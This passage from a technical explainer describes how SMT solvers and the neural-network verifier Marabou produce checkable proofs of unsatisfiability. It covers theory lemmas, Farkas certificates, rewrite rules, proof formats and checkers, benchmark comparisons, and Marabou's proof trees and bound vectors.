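Today's solvers learn clauses by resolution, so the lower bounds still apply to them. The new algorithms are no replacement for these solvers. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's algorithm only beats the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT formulas with more than 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. By comparison, the simplified formula behind the 200 TB Pythagorean proof has 3,745 variables. Majdoddin's improvements lower the threshold to 2^(8.6 billion), and no algorithm built on the same plan could bring it below about 2^6000.

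## Why are proofs from SMT solvers harder to produce and check?

The certificates described so far are for Boolean formulas. SMT formulas can also involve data such as numbers and functions, and each kind of data needs its own kinds of proof step. The solver also simplifies the user's formula heavily before it starts to search. A certificate that begins after this simplification proves only that the simplified formula is unsatisfiable.

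### How an SMT solver combines two kinds of reasoning

Most SMT solvers contain a SAT solver and several theory solvers, each of which handles one kind of data. The usual method, as Hitarth, Codel and colleagues explain in *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024), starts by replacing every statement about data with a Boolean variable. Take three constraints on the numbers x and y:

- x ≥ 1
- x ≤ 0 or y ≥ 3
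- y ≤ 2

Let A stand for x ≥ 1, B for x ≤ 0, C for y ≥ 3 and D for y ≤ 2. The constraints become the clauses A, "B or C" and D. The SAT solver treats the four variables as unrelated, so it may make A, B and D true. The theory solver for arithmetic then looks for values of x and y that satisfy all three. There are none, because x can't be both at least 1 and at most 0, so it returns the clause "not A or not B". This is a theory lemma, a clause that holds because of arithmetic, not Boolean logic.

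The SAT solver adds the lemma to its clauses and tries A, C and D instead. The theory solver returns a second lemma, "not C or not D". Unit propagation alone then leads to a conflict. A rules out B, so C must be true. C rules out D, but the third clause requires D.

A DRAT checker can confirm this last conflict if it has the two lemmas, but it can't confirm the lemmas themselves, because nothing in the Boolean formula prevents A and B from both being true. According to *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024), producing a proof for an SMT solver therefore reduces to proving its theory lemmas. That is true for formulas that are already in clauses, but most SMT problems are not in that form.

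### From the user's formula to the empty clause

A full certificate has to justify six kinds of work:

- Preprocessing changes the whole formula. If the formula states that x = y + 1, for example, the solver may replace x by y + 1 everywhere.
- Term rewriting replaces an expression with a simpler equal one, such as x + 0 with x.
- Conversion to clauses introduces variables for parts of the formula, together with clauses that define them.
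- Quantifier instances apply a general statement to a particular case. From "f(n) > n for every n", the solver may derive f(3) > 3.
- Theory lemmas rule out combinations of statements that no data can satisfy.
- The Boolean refutation derives the empty clause from all the resulting clauses.

Philipp shows several of these together in a small query. The query asserts that a = b, p(a) is true and p(b) is false, where p is an unspecified property. Its eight-step certificate comes from a version of the solver z3 that AI agents extended for Philipp's project. Below, N stands for the formula "not p(b)" and E for the formula "p(a) and p(b) have the same truth value".

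1. a = b (from the query)
2. p(a) (from the query)
3. N (from the query)
4. not N or not p(b) (definition of N)
5. not p(b) (RUP from 3 and 4)
6. E or not a = b (congruence)
7. not E or not p(a) or p(b) (definition of E)
8. the empty clause (RUP from 1, 2, 6, 7 and 5)

In the last step, the checker starts with a = b and p(a). Step 6 then forces E to be true, step 7 forces p(b) to be true, and step 5 is false. Only step 6 is about equality. Steps 4 and 7 are part of the conversion to clauses, and step 5 is needed because the solver gives the formula "not p(b)" its own name.

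The solver has to find a useful quantifier instance among infinitely many, but checking the instance is easy. The checker substitutes a value, such as 3, for n in the general statement and compares the result with the instance. Statements that something exists take more care. If, according to the formula, some number has a property, the solver may call this number c, but the checker has to make sure that the formula doesn't already use c for something else.

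### Proving lemmas about numbers

For linear arithmetic, a theory lemma has a short certificate that anyone can check with a few multiplications and additions. The certificate is a list of multipliers, like those used to show that a system of linear equations has no solution. The multipliers for inequalities must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

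Write each constraint as F ≥ 0 or F > 0, where F is a linear expression. Farkas' lemma states that the constraints on F₁ to Fₙ have no solution in the real numbers exactly when there are multipliers λ₁ to λₙ, none of them negative, for which the sum

λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + λₙFₙ

is either −1, or 0 with a positive multiplier on at least one strict inequality (one with ">"). The multipliers form a Farkas vector.

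For example, suppose that x + y ≥ 4, 2x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2. In the required form these are:

- x + y − 4 ≥ 0
- 3 − 2x ≥ 0
- 2 − y ≥ 0

The multipliers 2, 1 and 2 give

2(x + y − 4) + (3 − 2x) + 2(2 − y) = −1.

If all three constraints held, the left side would be a sum of nonnegative numbers, so it couldn't be −1. This proves the lemma "x + y < 4 or 2x > 3 or y > 2". A checker only needs this easy half of Farkas' lemma. The other half guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other, and linear programming methods such as the simplex algorithm can find them.

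Some lemmas need more than one vector of multipliers. To prove that every x is negative, zero or positive, a certificate has to show that x ≥ 0, x ≤ 0 and x ≠ 0 can't all be true. Because x ≠ 0 isn't a linear inequality, Hitarth and colleagues split it into the cases x > 0 and x < 0 and give a vector for each.

Proofs about integers are harder. The constraint 2x = 1 has no integer solution, but x = ½ satisfies it, so no Farkas vector can refute it. A proof has to use the fact that x is an integer, for example by rounding x ≥ ½ up to x ≥ 1 and x ≤ ½ down to x ≤ 0. Adding these two bounds gives a contradiction. Larger problems may need many such rounding steps and case splits, and if the solver doesn't record them, the checker has to do a difficult search to find them.

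### Functions and bit-vectors

Congruence is the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs: if s = t, then f(s) = f(t). It holds for every function, so a solver can reason about f without knowing what f computes. Hitarth and colleagues give an example that, with simpler names, consists of three statements:

- b = f(a)
- a = f(f(a))
- a ≠ f(b)

The first statement gives f(b) = f(f(a)) by congruence. The second then gives a = f(b), which contradicts the third. The certificate lists the terms, the two given equalities, the equality derived by congruence and the violated inequality. The checker groups equal terms. Before it accepts a congruence step, it checks that both sides apply the same function and that the inputs are already in the same group.

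For bit-vectors, many solvers avoid theory lemmas altogether. They use bit-blasting, which turns each bit into a Boolean variable and each arithmetic operation into a circuit, and leave the rest to a SAT solver. Suppose x has two bits and the query says that x + x = 1. The lowest bit of x + x is the exclusive or of x's lowest bit with itself. Let s be the lowest bit of the sum and b the lowest bit of x. The relevant clauses are:

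1. not s or b
2. not s or not b
3. s

The third clause is there because the lowest bit of 1 is 1. A single LRAT line refutes the query:

```
4 0 3 1 2 0
```

Clause 3 makes s true, clause 1 makes b true, and clause 2 is then false. This line only shows that the three clauses have no solution. A full certificate must also show that the clauses follow from x + x = 1. The same step for multiplication or division means justifying a large circuit, unless the translation has been proved correct in general, as in Lean's `bv_decide`.

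In *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019), Ozdemir, Niemetz and colleagues tried three ways of including DRAT proofs from a SAT solver in the larger proofs produced by CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. This lets an SMT solver use a fast, off-the-shelf SAT solver without users having to trust the SAT solver's answers.

### Why RAT steps are unsound with theories

RAT steps are safe for Boolean formulas because changing one variable repairs any solution they exclude. With theories, this repair can fail. Hitarth and colleagues show this with three statements about a real number x, where p stands for x < 0, q for x ≥ 1 and r for x ≥ 2:

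- not p or q
- p or r
- q or not r

The number 2 satisfies all three clauses, since it makes p false and q and r true. Suppose a certificate adds the clause p. Only the first clause contains "not p", so the RAT check sets p and q to false. The second clause then forces r to be true, which makes the third clause false. The check succeeds, and the step is valid in Boolean logic, because every clause stays true when p is changed to true.

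But p can't change independently of q, because if both were true, x would have to be below 0 and at least 1. The original formula has a solution, but adding the new clause leaves it with none, so a checker that allowed this step could accept a false claim that the original has no solution.

RUP steps don't have this problem because they add only clauses that follow from the existing ones. Certificates for SMT solvers therefore normally allow RUP steps and use separate rules to define new names. RAT steps are still safe in the SAT proof if bit-blasting has turned the whole query into a Boolean formula, because its variables are then independent bits.

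### Lemmas as extra clauses

The simplest way to extend SAT certificates to SMT is to record the theory lemmas alongside the learned clauses. Hitarth and colleagues did this in a format called eDRAT. For the constraints on x and y at the start of this section, with the variables A to D as 1 to 4, the clauses look like this:

```
a 1 0
a 2 3 0
a 4 0
t -1 -2 0
t -3 -4 0
0
```

The letter `a` marks clauses from the problem and `t` marks theory lemmas. The last line is the empty clause. The file also defines what each variable stands for.

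The checking program Valido first finds which lemmas the refutation needs by running DRAT-trim with RAT steps switched off and the lemmas added as input clauses. An unverified program then searches for a Farkas vector or a congruence proof for each needed lemma, and a checker verified in Lean confirms it. On average, the refutations needed about an eighth of the lemmas in linear real arithmetic and half of those about functions and equality. The solver doesn't have to justify any lemma while it runs, and lemmas the refutation doesn't need require no justification.

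The trusted base includes DRAT-trim, because its verdict on the Boolean part is final, but not the unverified search. The larger gap is that eDRAT starts from clauses and omits everything cvc5 did to produce them. Hitarth and colleagues suggest producing separate proofs for the preprocessing, checking each translation afterwards, or proving the preprocessor itself correct.

Ordinary DRAT is enough for a few theories. *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* covers properties that can only change in one direction as variables become true. One example is whether two points in a network are connected, since adding a link never disconnects them. The method adds Boolean clauses that define the property, so a standard checker can confirm the lemmas as RUP steps.

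The solver OpenSMT writes the justification for each lemma itself. *Theory-Specific Proof Steps Witnessing Correctness* describes its certificates, which extend DRAT with steps for arithmetic and functions. Unlike eDRAT, they also cover part of the conversion to clauses. Their overhead is higher, though. Hitarth and colleagues point out that OpenSMT solved 25% fewer problems in linear real arithmetic when it had to produce certificates.

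### The rewriting problem

An SMT solver may apply thousands of small simplifications to a formula. For speed, it makes many of them at once in ordinary program code and may record only the expressions before and after. A checker could confirm the result by running the same code, but then users would have to trust that code. Otherwise, the checker needs the steps that lead from the first expression to the second.

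cvc5's developers address this with RARE, a small language for declaring rewrite rules. A rule that removes a double negation looks like this:

```
(define-rule bool-double-not-elim ((t Bool)) (not (not t)) t)
```

One declared rule is that "not not t" equals t for every Boolean t. When cvc5 produces a detailed proof, it tries to connect the two expressions in an unexplained step through a chain of such rules. If it succeeds, the chain replaces the step, and the fast code needs no changes. If it fails, the step remains a hole, meaning that it lacks enough detail to check.

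The checker then has to trust the declared rules, but each rule is short and can be proved separately. In *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues report that a program can turn RARE rules into Isabelle lemmas. They also changed Isabelle so that it can use these lemmas without new code for every rule.

Some rewrites fit badly into this scheme. An example from Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *LEAN-SMT*, is the equation

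1 · (x + y) · z / 4 = 1 / (2 · 2) · (z · y + x · z).

A chain of elementary rules could prove it, but would be tedious and get longer as the expressions grew. Mohamed and colleagues instead wrote a program that expands both sides into a standard form and compares them. They proved the program correct in Lean, which took about 70 theorems.

### Formats and their checkers

SAT solver developers settled on a handful of closely related proof formats, but SMT solvers have no standard format. *Proofs in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* describes the main challenge as keeping enough information for a proof without slowing the solver down too much. Developers have made different compromises, and their formats often follow the inner workings of one solver.

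LFSC and Eunoia are logical frameworks, which means that the checker reads the proof rules from a separate file. Developers can support another theory by adding rules to this file, without changing the checker. However, a mistake in a rule could let a false claim pass. cvc5 can write proofs for both frameworks. Its own set of rules, the Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC), had more than 662 rules in 2025. A C++ program called Ethos checks CPC proofs using Eunoia definitions of these rules.

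The rules vary widely. Under one rule for products of real numbers, x · y ≤ b · x + a · y − a · b holds exactly when x ≤ a and y ≥ b, or x ≥ a and y ≤ b. The rule is correct because the inequality is equivalent to (x − a)(y − b) ≤ 0.

Alethe, which began as the format of the solver veriT, has a fixed set of 103 rules and covers linear arithmetic, unspecified functions and quantifiers. Lachnitt and colleagues count two of its rules as holes. One is for any step that no other rule covers. The other lets a solver state a fact about linear inequalities over the integers without explaining it, and checking that fact can take more than polynomial time.

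Carcara is an independent checker for Alethe, written in Rust. Andreotti, one of its developers, notes that Carcara needed a separate checking procedure for each rule. It can fill in most of the unexplained integer steps from veriT by calling cvc5 to produce a detailed proof of each. Carcara itself isn't verified, so it belongs to the trusted base.

Sharing a format was difficult. Isabelle could already replay Alethe proofs from veriT, so Lachnitt and colleagues extended cvc5 to write Alethe and expected Isabelle to accept the result. But Isabelle lacked some of Alethe's rules, relied on veriT behavior that wasn't part of the format, and in places interpreted an ambiguous specification differently. The researchers had to rework Isabelle's code and clarify the specification. Some CPC rules also had no counterpart in Alethe. Even the rule that derives G from F and "F implies G" had to be translated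 into several Alethe steps.

### Proof assistants as checkers

*Extending SMTCoq, a Certified Checker for SMT* (Ekici, Katz et al., 2016) describes SMTCoq, which connects the proof assistant Coq with SAT and SMT solvers. SMTCoq works by reflection, running a verified checker inside Coq. This is fast, but if a solver's proof format changes, someone has to prove the checker correct again. In 2025 SMTCoq could read proofs only from CVC4 and from versions of veriT up to 2016.

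Isabelle and Lean-SMT instead replay each step through the kernel. If a step contains an error or uses an unsupported rule, the replay fails there without producing a false theorem. Mohamed and colleagues chose this method for Lean-SMT because Lean's kernel is slow at running a checker and cvc5's proof rules keep changing. In 2025, Lean-SMT supported about 200 CPC rules, roughly 30% of the total, most of them with one Lean theorem per rule. When it can't reconstruct a step, it leaves that step for the user to prove.

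Replay must also account for differences between the two logics. SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, assumes that every type has at least one member, but a Lean type may be empty. A solver's proof that relies on this assumption could be invalid in Lean, so Lean-SMT requires Lean to establish that the type has a member whenever a step depends on the assumption.

| Checker | What it covers | Where gaps remain | What users trust |
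|---|---|---|---|
| LFSC checker | Proofs from cvc5 for many theories | Rules not yet written in LFSC | The checker and the rule definitions |
| Carcara | Alethe: linear arithmetic, functions, quantifiers | Two kinds of hole | The checker |
| Ethos | CPC proofs from cvc5 | Holes left by cvc5 | The checker and the rule definitions |
| SMTCoq | Quantifier-free proofs from older solvers | Newer solvers and formats | Coq's kernel, and code extraction if it runs outside Coq |
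| Isabelle | Alethe | Steps it fails to replay | Isabelle's kernel |
| Lean-SMT | About 200 CPC rules for linear arithmetic, functions and quantifiers | The other 70% of rules, and holes left by cvc5 | Lean's kernel |

When any of these tools checks a problem from a file, users also have to trust the code that reads the file.

### How many proofs pass in full?

Mohamed and colleagues compared three of the checkers on 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from the 2024 SMT competition. The problems involve linear arithmetic and unspecified functions, and about half also involve quantifiers. The solver and the checker together had 20 minutes per problem.

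| Solver and checker | Proofs produced | Accepted | Accepted without holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 and Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
| cvc5 and Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
| veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

Ethos accepted 98% of the proofs it received, but some of these had holes, which are steps where the user still has to trust cvc5. It checked 84% of the proofs in full, which covers 73% of all the problems. Lean-SMT checked 65% of the proofs in full.

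Among the 11,804 problems without quantifiers, Lean-SMT accepted 5,091 proofs and SMTCoq 4,178, but 222 of Lean-SMT's proofs had holes. The gap was therefore smaller than the first comparison suggests, even though SMTCoq depends on a solver from 2016. SMTCoq was also faster on these problems. Lean-SMT, however, handles quantifiers and works with a current solver.

Lean-SMT's checking time was within ten times that of Ethos on most problems. In a separate test, Mohamed and colleagues used 5,000 problems that originally came from Isabelle users' proofs. cvc5 produced proofs for 2,868 of them, and Lean-SMT accepted all but two. It replayed 98% in under a second, so checking adds little delay in this kind of everyday use.

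### How much producing a proof slows the solver

Hitarth and colleagues measured the overhead of producing proofs by running cvc5 with and without them on two sets from the SMT-LIB benchmark library, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. In the table, ALF is an earlier version of Eunoia, and the times are averages for unsatisfiable problems.

| Format | Real arithmetic: proofs | Real arithmetic: time | Functions: proofs | Functions: time |
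|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proofs | – | 31.9 s | – | 0.72 s |
| eDRAT | 639 | 31.5 s | 4,353 | 0.92 s |
| ALF | 591 | 56.3 s | 4,335 | 5.54 s |
| LFSC | 503 | 85.8 s | 4,283 | 12.8 s |

With proof production turned off, cvc5 showed that 639 of the arithmetic problems and 4,353 of the function problems were unsatisfiable, so eDRAT missed none of them. LFSC proofs made cvc5 almost three times slower on arithmetic and about 17 times slower on functions. In some cases cvc5 found the answer but ran out of time while assembling the proof.

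The comparison favours eDRAT because proofs in the other two formats also cover preprocessing. For functions, those formats also required cvc5 to switch off symmetry breaking. Symmetry breaking helps a lot on these problems, so losing it explains much of the slowdown. eDRAT could leave it on only because its certificates start after preprocessing and don't have to justify it. CaDiCaL's SAT certificates show that detailed proofs needn't slow the solver this much, but CaDiCaL has far fewer kinds of step to justify.

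Checking a proof could take much longer than solving the problem. On a group of 34 arithmetic problems, cvc5 took 33 seconds on average without producing proofs, while the ALF checker averaged 559 seconds on the 26 proofs it managed to check. Valido took 3.5 seconds per proof on the same group. It was usually faster than the other checkers, but on one problem with very large lemmas it took 28 seconds, mostly searching for Farkas vectors, while the ALF checker took 1.7 seconds.

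### z3 and the SMT competition

z3, the solver behind Verus, has weaker proof support than cvc5. According to Hitarth and colleagues, it covers only some of its theories and writes coarser steps. Isabelle has long been able to replay proofs from one version of z3, but Lachnitt and colleagues decided against building on that format because of its coarse steps, thin documentation and known bugs that the developers don't plan to fix soon. Z3's *Proofs for SMT*, a set of slides from the project itself, credits the CVC family of solvers with proofs for all but a few theories.

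Users still run into this difference. *Challenging Benchmarks for Diagrammatic Equivalence of Circuits in TPTP and SMT-LIB* (2026) tested several tools on problems from quantum circuit verification, where users wanted independently checkable proofs. After looking at what each tool could produce, it left out z3 and kept cvc5 and the theorem prover Vampire.

The main SMT contest, SMT-COMP, doesn't require certificates. For a time it had a separate Proof Exhibition Track, in which each team submitted a solver and a checker for its own proof format. Checkers were supposed to report "holey" if a proof had unchecked steps but was otherwise correct. The track had no winners because there was no common definition of a valid proof.

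The 2023 results varied greatly with the type of problem. In SMT-COMP's *Equality+LinearArith (Proof Exhibition Track)* (2023), the version of cvc5 that wrote LFSC proofs succeeded on 11,785 of 12,406 problems. In SMT-COMP's *QF_LIA (Proof Exhibition Track)* (2023), which covers linear integer arithmetic, it succeeded on only 695 of 1,208, while SMTInterpol, which bases its proofs on resolution and a minimal set of axioms, succeeded on 1,156. Bit-vectors combined with functions were harder still. SMT-COMP's *QF_UFBV (Proof Exhibition Track)* (2023) lists 69 successes out of 172 for cvc5 with LFSC and three for cvc5 with another format.

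Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 SMT competition had a proof track. Under the 2026 rules (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, 2026), solvers in one track have to supply a solution for satisfiable problems, and a separate program checks it. But for an "unsatisfiable" answer, the organisers compare the answer with the problem's known status. If the status is unknown, the answer counts as correct unless another solver with no known errors disagrees, in which case the organisers drop the problem.

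In another track, solvers must return a small part of the problem that is unsatisfiable on its own. The organisers run several other solvers on this part and accept it if more of them answer "unsatisfiable" than "satisfiable". This check can expose a bug in one solver, but not a mistake that most of them share.

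## How does Marabou prove that a neural network has no counterexample?

Marabou is a neural network verifier developed mainly at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It works much like an SMT solver specialized for linear arithmetic combined with neurons such as ReLUs. At first, users had to trust its "unsatisfiable" verdicts without a proof. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates for these verdicts. They knew of no other neural network verifier that produced them.

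Marabou splits a query into cases according to which neurons are on or off, then shows that the linear constraints in each case contradict each other. The certificate is a tree of these cases. Each branch ends with a short proof of contradiction, usually a list of multipliers.

### Turning a network into constraints

Marabou gives each ReLU neuron two variables, b for the value before the ReLU function and f for the value after it. A query consists of linear equations, lower and upper bounds on variables, and ReLU constraints of the form f = ReLU(b).

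The toy network that Isac and colleagues use has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in a row, and one output, y. The query asks whether any input with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1 gives an output between 0.25 and 0.5. In Marabou's form, it looks like this:

- Equations: b₁ = x₁ − x₂, b₂ = −2f₁, y = f₂
- Bounds: 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, 0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.5, 0.25 ≤ f₂ ≤ 0.5
- ReLU constraints: f₁ = ReLU(b₁), f₂ = ReLU(b₂)

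The bounds on f₂ simply repeat those on y, since the two are equal.

This query is easy to solve by hand. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 1, so f₁ is at least 1 and b₂ is at most −2. The second neuron therefore outputs 0 and y is always 0, which makes the query unsatisfiable.

Real queries also contain constants and comparisons. Marabou can treat a constant as a variable whose lower and upper bounds are equal. Comparisons come up in the aircraft networks, for example, which score five advisories and choose the one with the lowest score. A query about "clear of conflict" therefore requires its score to be no higher than each of the other four. For each comparison, Marabou introduces a variable equal to the "clear of conflict" score minus the other score and gives it an upper bound of 0. All the linear constraints then become equations with 0 on the right-hand side, plus bounds.

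### Simplex and case splits

Marabou first sets the ReLU constraints aside and looks for values that satisfy the equations and bounds. It uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may be outside their bounds, and simplex tries to bring those within bounds one at a time.

To do this, Simplex solves each equation for one variable, called a basic variable. It can change any of the other variables directly and recalculate the basic ones from the equations. To change a basic variable, Simplex first swaps it with a variable on the right-hand side of its equation. This swap, called a pivot, involves solving the equation for the other variable and substituting the result into the other equations.

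Simplex reports that the constraints have no solution when a basic variable is out of bounds and no variable on the right-hand side of its equation can move in the direction that would help. For example, with both neurons of the toy network on, it may reach the equation b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂ with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Then b₂ is −2, but the input of a neuron that is on can't be negative. Raising b₂ would take a smaller x₁ or a larger x₂, but x₁ is already at its lower bound and x₂ at its upper bound.

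If Simplex does find values, Marabou tests them against the ReLU constraints. If these hold too, the values are a counterexample. Otherwise, Marabou may still be able to repair them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, which describes Marabou's predecessor, show this with a different small network. It has one input x, a single layer of two neurons, and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can give a y between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0:

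1. y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output equation no longer holds, so it raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, so it raises the input to 0.5 as well.
4. The network's equations then require x = 0.5 and an input of −0.5 for the second neuron, whose output is already 0.

Everything now holds, and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting on any neuron.

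When repairs don't work, the verifier splits on a neuron, creating one case where the neuron is off (b ≤ 0 and f = 0) and one where it is on (b ≥ 0 and f = b). In each case, linear constraints replace the ReLU constraint, and Simplex can start again. Reluplex split on a neuron only after trying to repair it five times. Marabou's default repair method now tries instead to minimise the total violation of all ReLU constraints, but Marabou still splits when that fails.

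Each aircraft network has 300 ReLU neurons, so in the worst case there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. In practice, tighter bounds determine whether most neurons are on or off without a split. For example, if the verifier can deduce that b is at least 1, the neuron must be on. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds determined the rest. Even so, one property took more than 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four others.

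Katz and colleagues gave four general-purpose SMT solvers eight simple satisfiable queries, with a four-hour limit per query. CVC4 and z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

Part of this speed comes from floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. Exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of pivots. To limit rounding error, Reluplex measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots and, if it exceeded one millionth, rebuilt the current equations from the original ones. Katz and colleagues point out that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness. Rounding error could still make the solver report "unsatisfiable" when a counterexample exists, which is one reason to want a certificate.

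### The proof tree

The certificate copies the shape of the search. Its root is the query, each inner node is a split on a neuron, and each leaf contains a proof that the constraints collected along its branch contradict each other. Isac and colleagues give a tree with three leaves for their toy network:

| Leaf | First neuron | Second neuron | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | no split needed | (−1, 0, 0) |
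| 2 | on | off | f₂ |
| 3 | on | on | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

In a counterexample, each neuron's input would be either at most 0 or at least 0, so at every split in the tree, the counterexample would match at least one branch. Following the matching branches would lead to a leaf whose constraints the counterexample satisfies, but the leaf's proof shows that nothing satisfies them all. Because every split has a branch for each case, the tree needs no separate certificate that the cases cover everything, unlike a cube-and-conquer proof.

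The second leaf has the simplest proof. If the second neuron is off, f₂ is 0, but the query requires f₂ to be at least 0.25. The certificate only has to identify f₂ as the variable whose bounds contradict each other.

The tree can be exponentially large. Deciding such queries is NP-complete, even for networks with only ReLU neurons, so short certificates for all unsatisfiable queries would again mean that NP equals coNP.

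### One multiplier per equation

The other two leaves use a variant of Farkas' lemma, adapted to equations with bounded variables. Write the equations as A · V = 0, where V is the list of variables and A the table of their coefficients. Let l and u be the lists of lower and upper bounds. The constraints have no solution exactly when there is a vector w, with one number per equation, for which

wᵀ · A · V < 0 for every V with l ≤ V ≤ u.

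The product wᵀ · A · V is the sum of the equations' left-hand sides, each multiplied by its number in w. In any solution, every left-hand side is 0, so the sum is 0 too. If the bounds force the sum below 0, no solution exists.

After collecting terms, the sum has the form c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ. Its maximum comes from setting each variable with a positive coefficient to its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient to its lower bound. The numbers in w can be negative, because an equation stays true when multiplied by a negative number. The bounds don't need their own multipliers, because the coefficients determine which bounds to use and what to multiply each one by.

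For the first leaf, the equations are:

1. x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
2. −b₂ − 2f₁ = 0
3. f₂ − y = 0

The vector (−1, 0, 0) multiplies the first equation by −1 and ignores the others, which gives −x₁ + x₂ + b₁. x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1, and b₁ is at most 0 because the first neuron is off. So the sum is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 and can't be 0.

In the third leaf both neurons are on, which adds two equations:

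4. b₁ − f₁ = 0
5. b₂ − f₂ = 0

The vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) combines equations 1, 2 and 4:

−2(x₁ − x₂ − b₁) + (−b₂ − 2f₁) − 2(b₁ − f₁) = −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂

The terms with b₁ and f₁ cancel. Since the second neuron is on, b₂ is at least 0, so the sum is at most −2 · 2 + 2 · 1 − 0 = −2, but it should be 0. This contradiction refutes the leaf, which means all three cases are now shown to be impossible.

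### One vector per bound

Marabou gets these vectors from the equations that Simplex already computes. A pivot only multiplies equations by numbers and adds them together, so every equation that Simplex reaches is a combination of the original ones. To track the combination, the solver can add a different extra variable, fixed at 0, to each original equation. In any later equation, the coefficient of that variable is the original equation's multiplier. When an equation leads to a contradiction, its multipliers form the proof.

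However, Marabou also tightens bounds as it goes along, and later deductions build on earlier ones. Suppose that it has an equation e that expresses xᵢ through other variables with coefficients cⱼ. The new upper bound for xᵢ is the largest value that the current bounds allow for the right-hand side:

u(xᵢ) = Σ cⱼ · u(xⱼ) over positive cⱼ + Σ cⱼ · l(xⱼ) over negative cⱼ

Marabou can tighten bounds many thousands of times in a single run. Storing a separate proof for each new bound would take a lot of memory, often for bounds that the final contradiction doesn't depend on.

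Isac and colleagues instead keep only two vectors per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector shows how to derive the bound directly from the ground bounds, which are those stated in the query or added by a split. The vectors start at zero. Whenever Marabou tightens a bound, it combines the vectors of the bounds it used in the same way as the bounds themselves. If L and U stand for the vectors of lower and upper bounds, the rule for a new upper bound is

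U(xᵢ) = Σ cⱼ · U(xⱼ) over positive cⱼ + Σ cⱼ · L(xⱼ) over negative cⱼ + coef(e),

where coef(e) lists the multipliers that produce equation e from the original ones. The rule for lower bounds is the same with L and U swapped.

The vector for the third leaf comes from three such steps:

| Equation used | New bound | Vector for the new bound |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ = x₁ − x₂ | b₁ ≥ 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
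| f₁ = b₁ | f₁ ≥ 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| b₂ = −2f₁ | b₂ ≤ −2 | −2 · (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

The last bound contradicts b₂ ≥ 0. Marabou turns two contradictory bounds into a proof by subtracting the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's. Here b₂ ≥ 0 is a ground bound, so its vector is zero and the result is the upper bound's vector. With n variables and m equations, Marabou stores 2n vectors of m numbers each, no matter how many bounds it has deduced.

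After a split, Marabou treats the new bounds as ground bounds and resets their vectors to zero. The other vectors remain valid because a split only tightens bounds. Suppose a vector proves z ≤ 3 by subtracting one variable's lower bound of 1 from another's upper bound of 4. If a split lowers that upper bound to 2, the same vector proves z ≤ 1, which implies z ≤ 3.

In the 2022 version, each case with a neuron on added an equation, which is why the toy example's vectors grow from three numbers to five. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the solver avoids this by giving each ReLU neuron an extra variable from the start, equal to f − b. This variable can't be negative, and requiring it to be at most 0 switches the neuron on. Splits then change only bounds, so Simplex never has to rebuild its equations. In the developers' measurements, this more than halved Simplex's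 running time.

### Lemmas for ReLU neurons

Some bounds follow from a ReLU constraint instead of a linear equation, so no combination of equations can prove them. For example, suppose that b is at most 7 and the solver discovers that f is at most 5. Then b is at most 5 too, because a ReLU neuron's output is never smaller than its input. Isac and colleagues support five rules of this kind:

- If f has a positive lower bound, it is also a lower bound for b.
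- If b has a positive lower bound, it is also a lower bound for f.
- Any upper bound for f is also an upper bound for b.
- If b is at most 0 or some negative number, f is at most 0.
- If b has a positive upper bound, it is also an upper bound for f.

The certificate records each such deduction as a lemma containing the new bound, the rule, and a vector that proves the bound the rule was applied to. The new bound then counts as a ground bound in that node and all its descendants.

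With lemmas, the toy query needs no splits at all:

1. The first equation gives b₁ ≥ 1, with the vector (1, 0, 0). By the second rule, f₁ ≥ 1.
2. The second equation then gives b₂ ≤ −2, with the vector (0, 1, 0). By the fourth rule, f₂ ≤ 0.
3. This contradicts f₂ ≥ 0.25.

Two lemmas reduce the tree to a single node. In a large network, each neuron that a lemma settles can eliminate a split and everything below it. But Marabou records each lemma as soon as it finds it, whether or not the proof will need it, so certificates can contain many unnecessary lemmas.

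### What the checker does

The checker needs the query, the certificate and the list of permitted rules. It works through the tree one branch at a time:

1. It compares the query with the constraints at the root.
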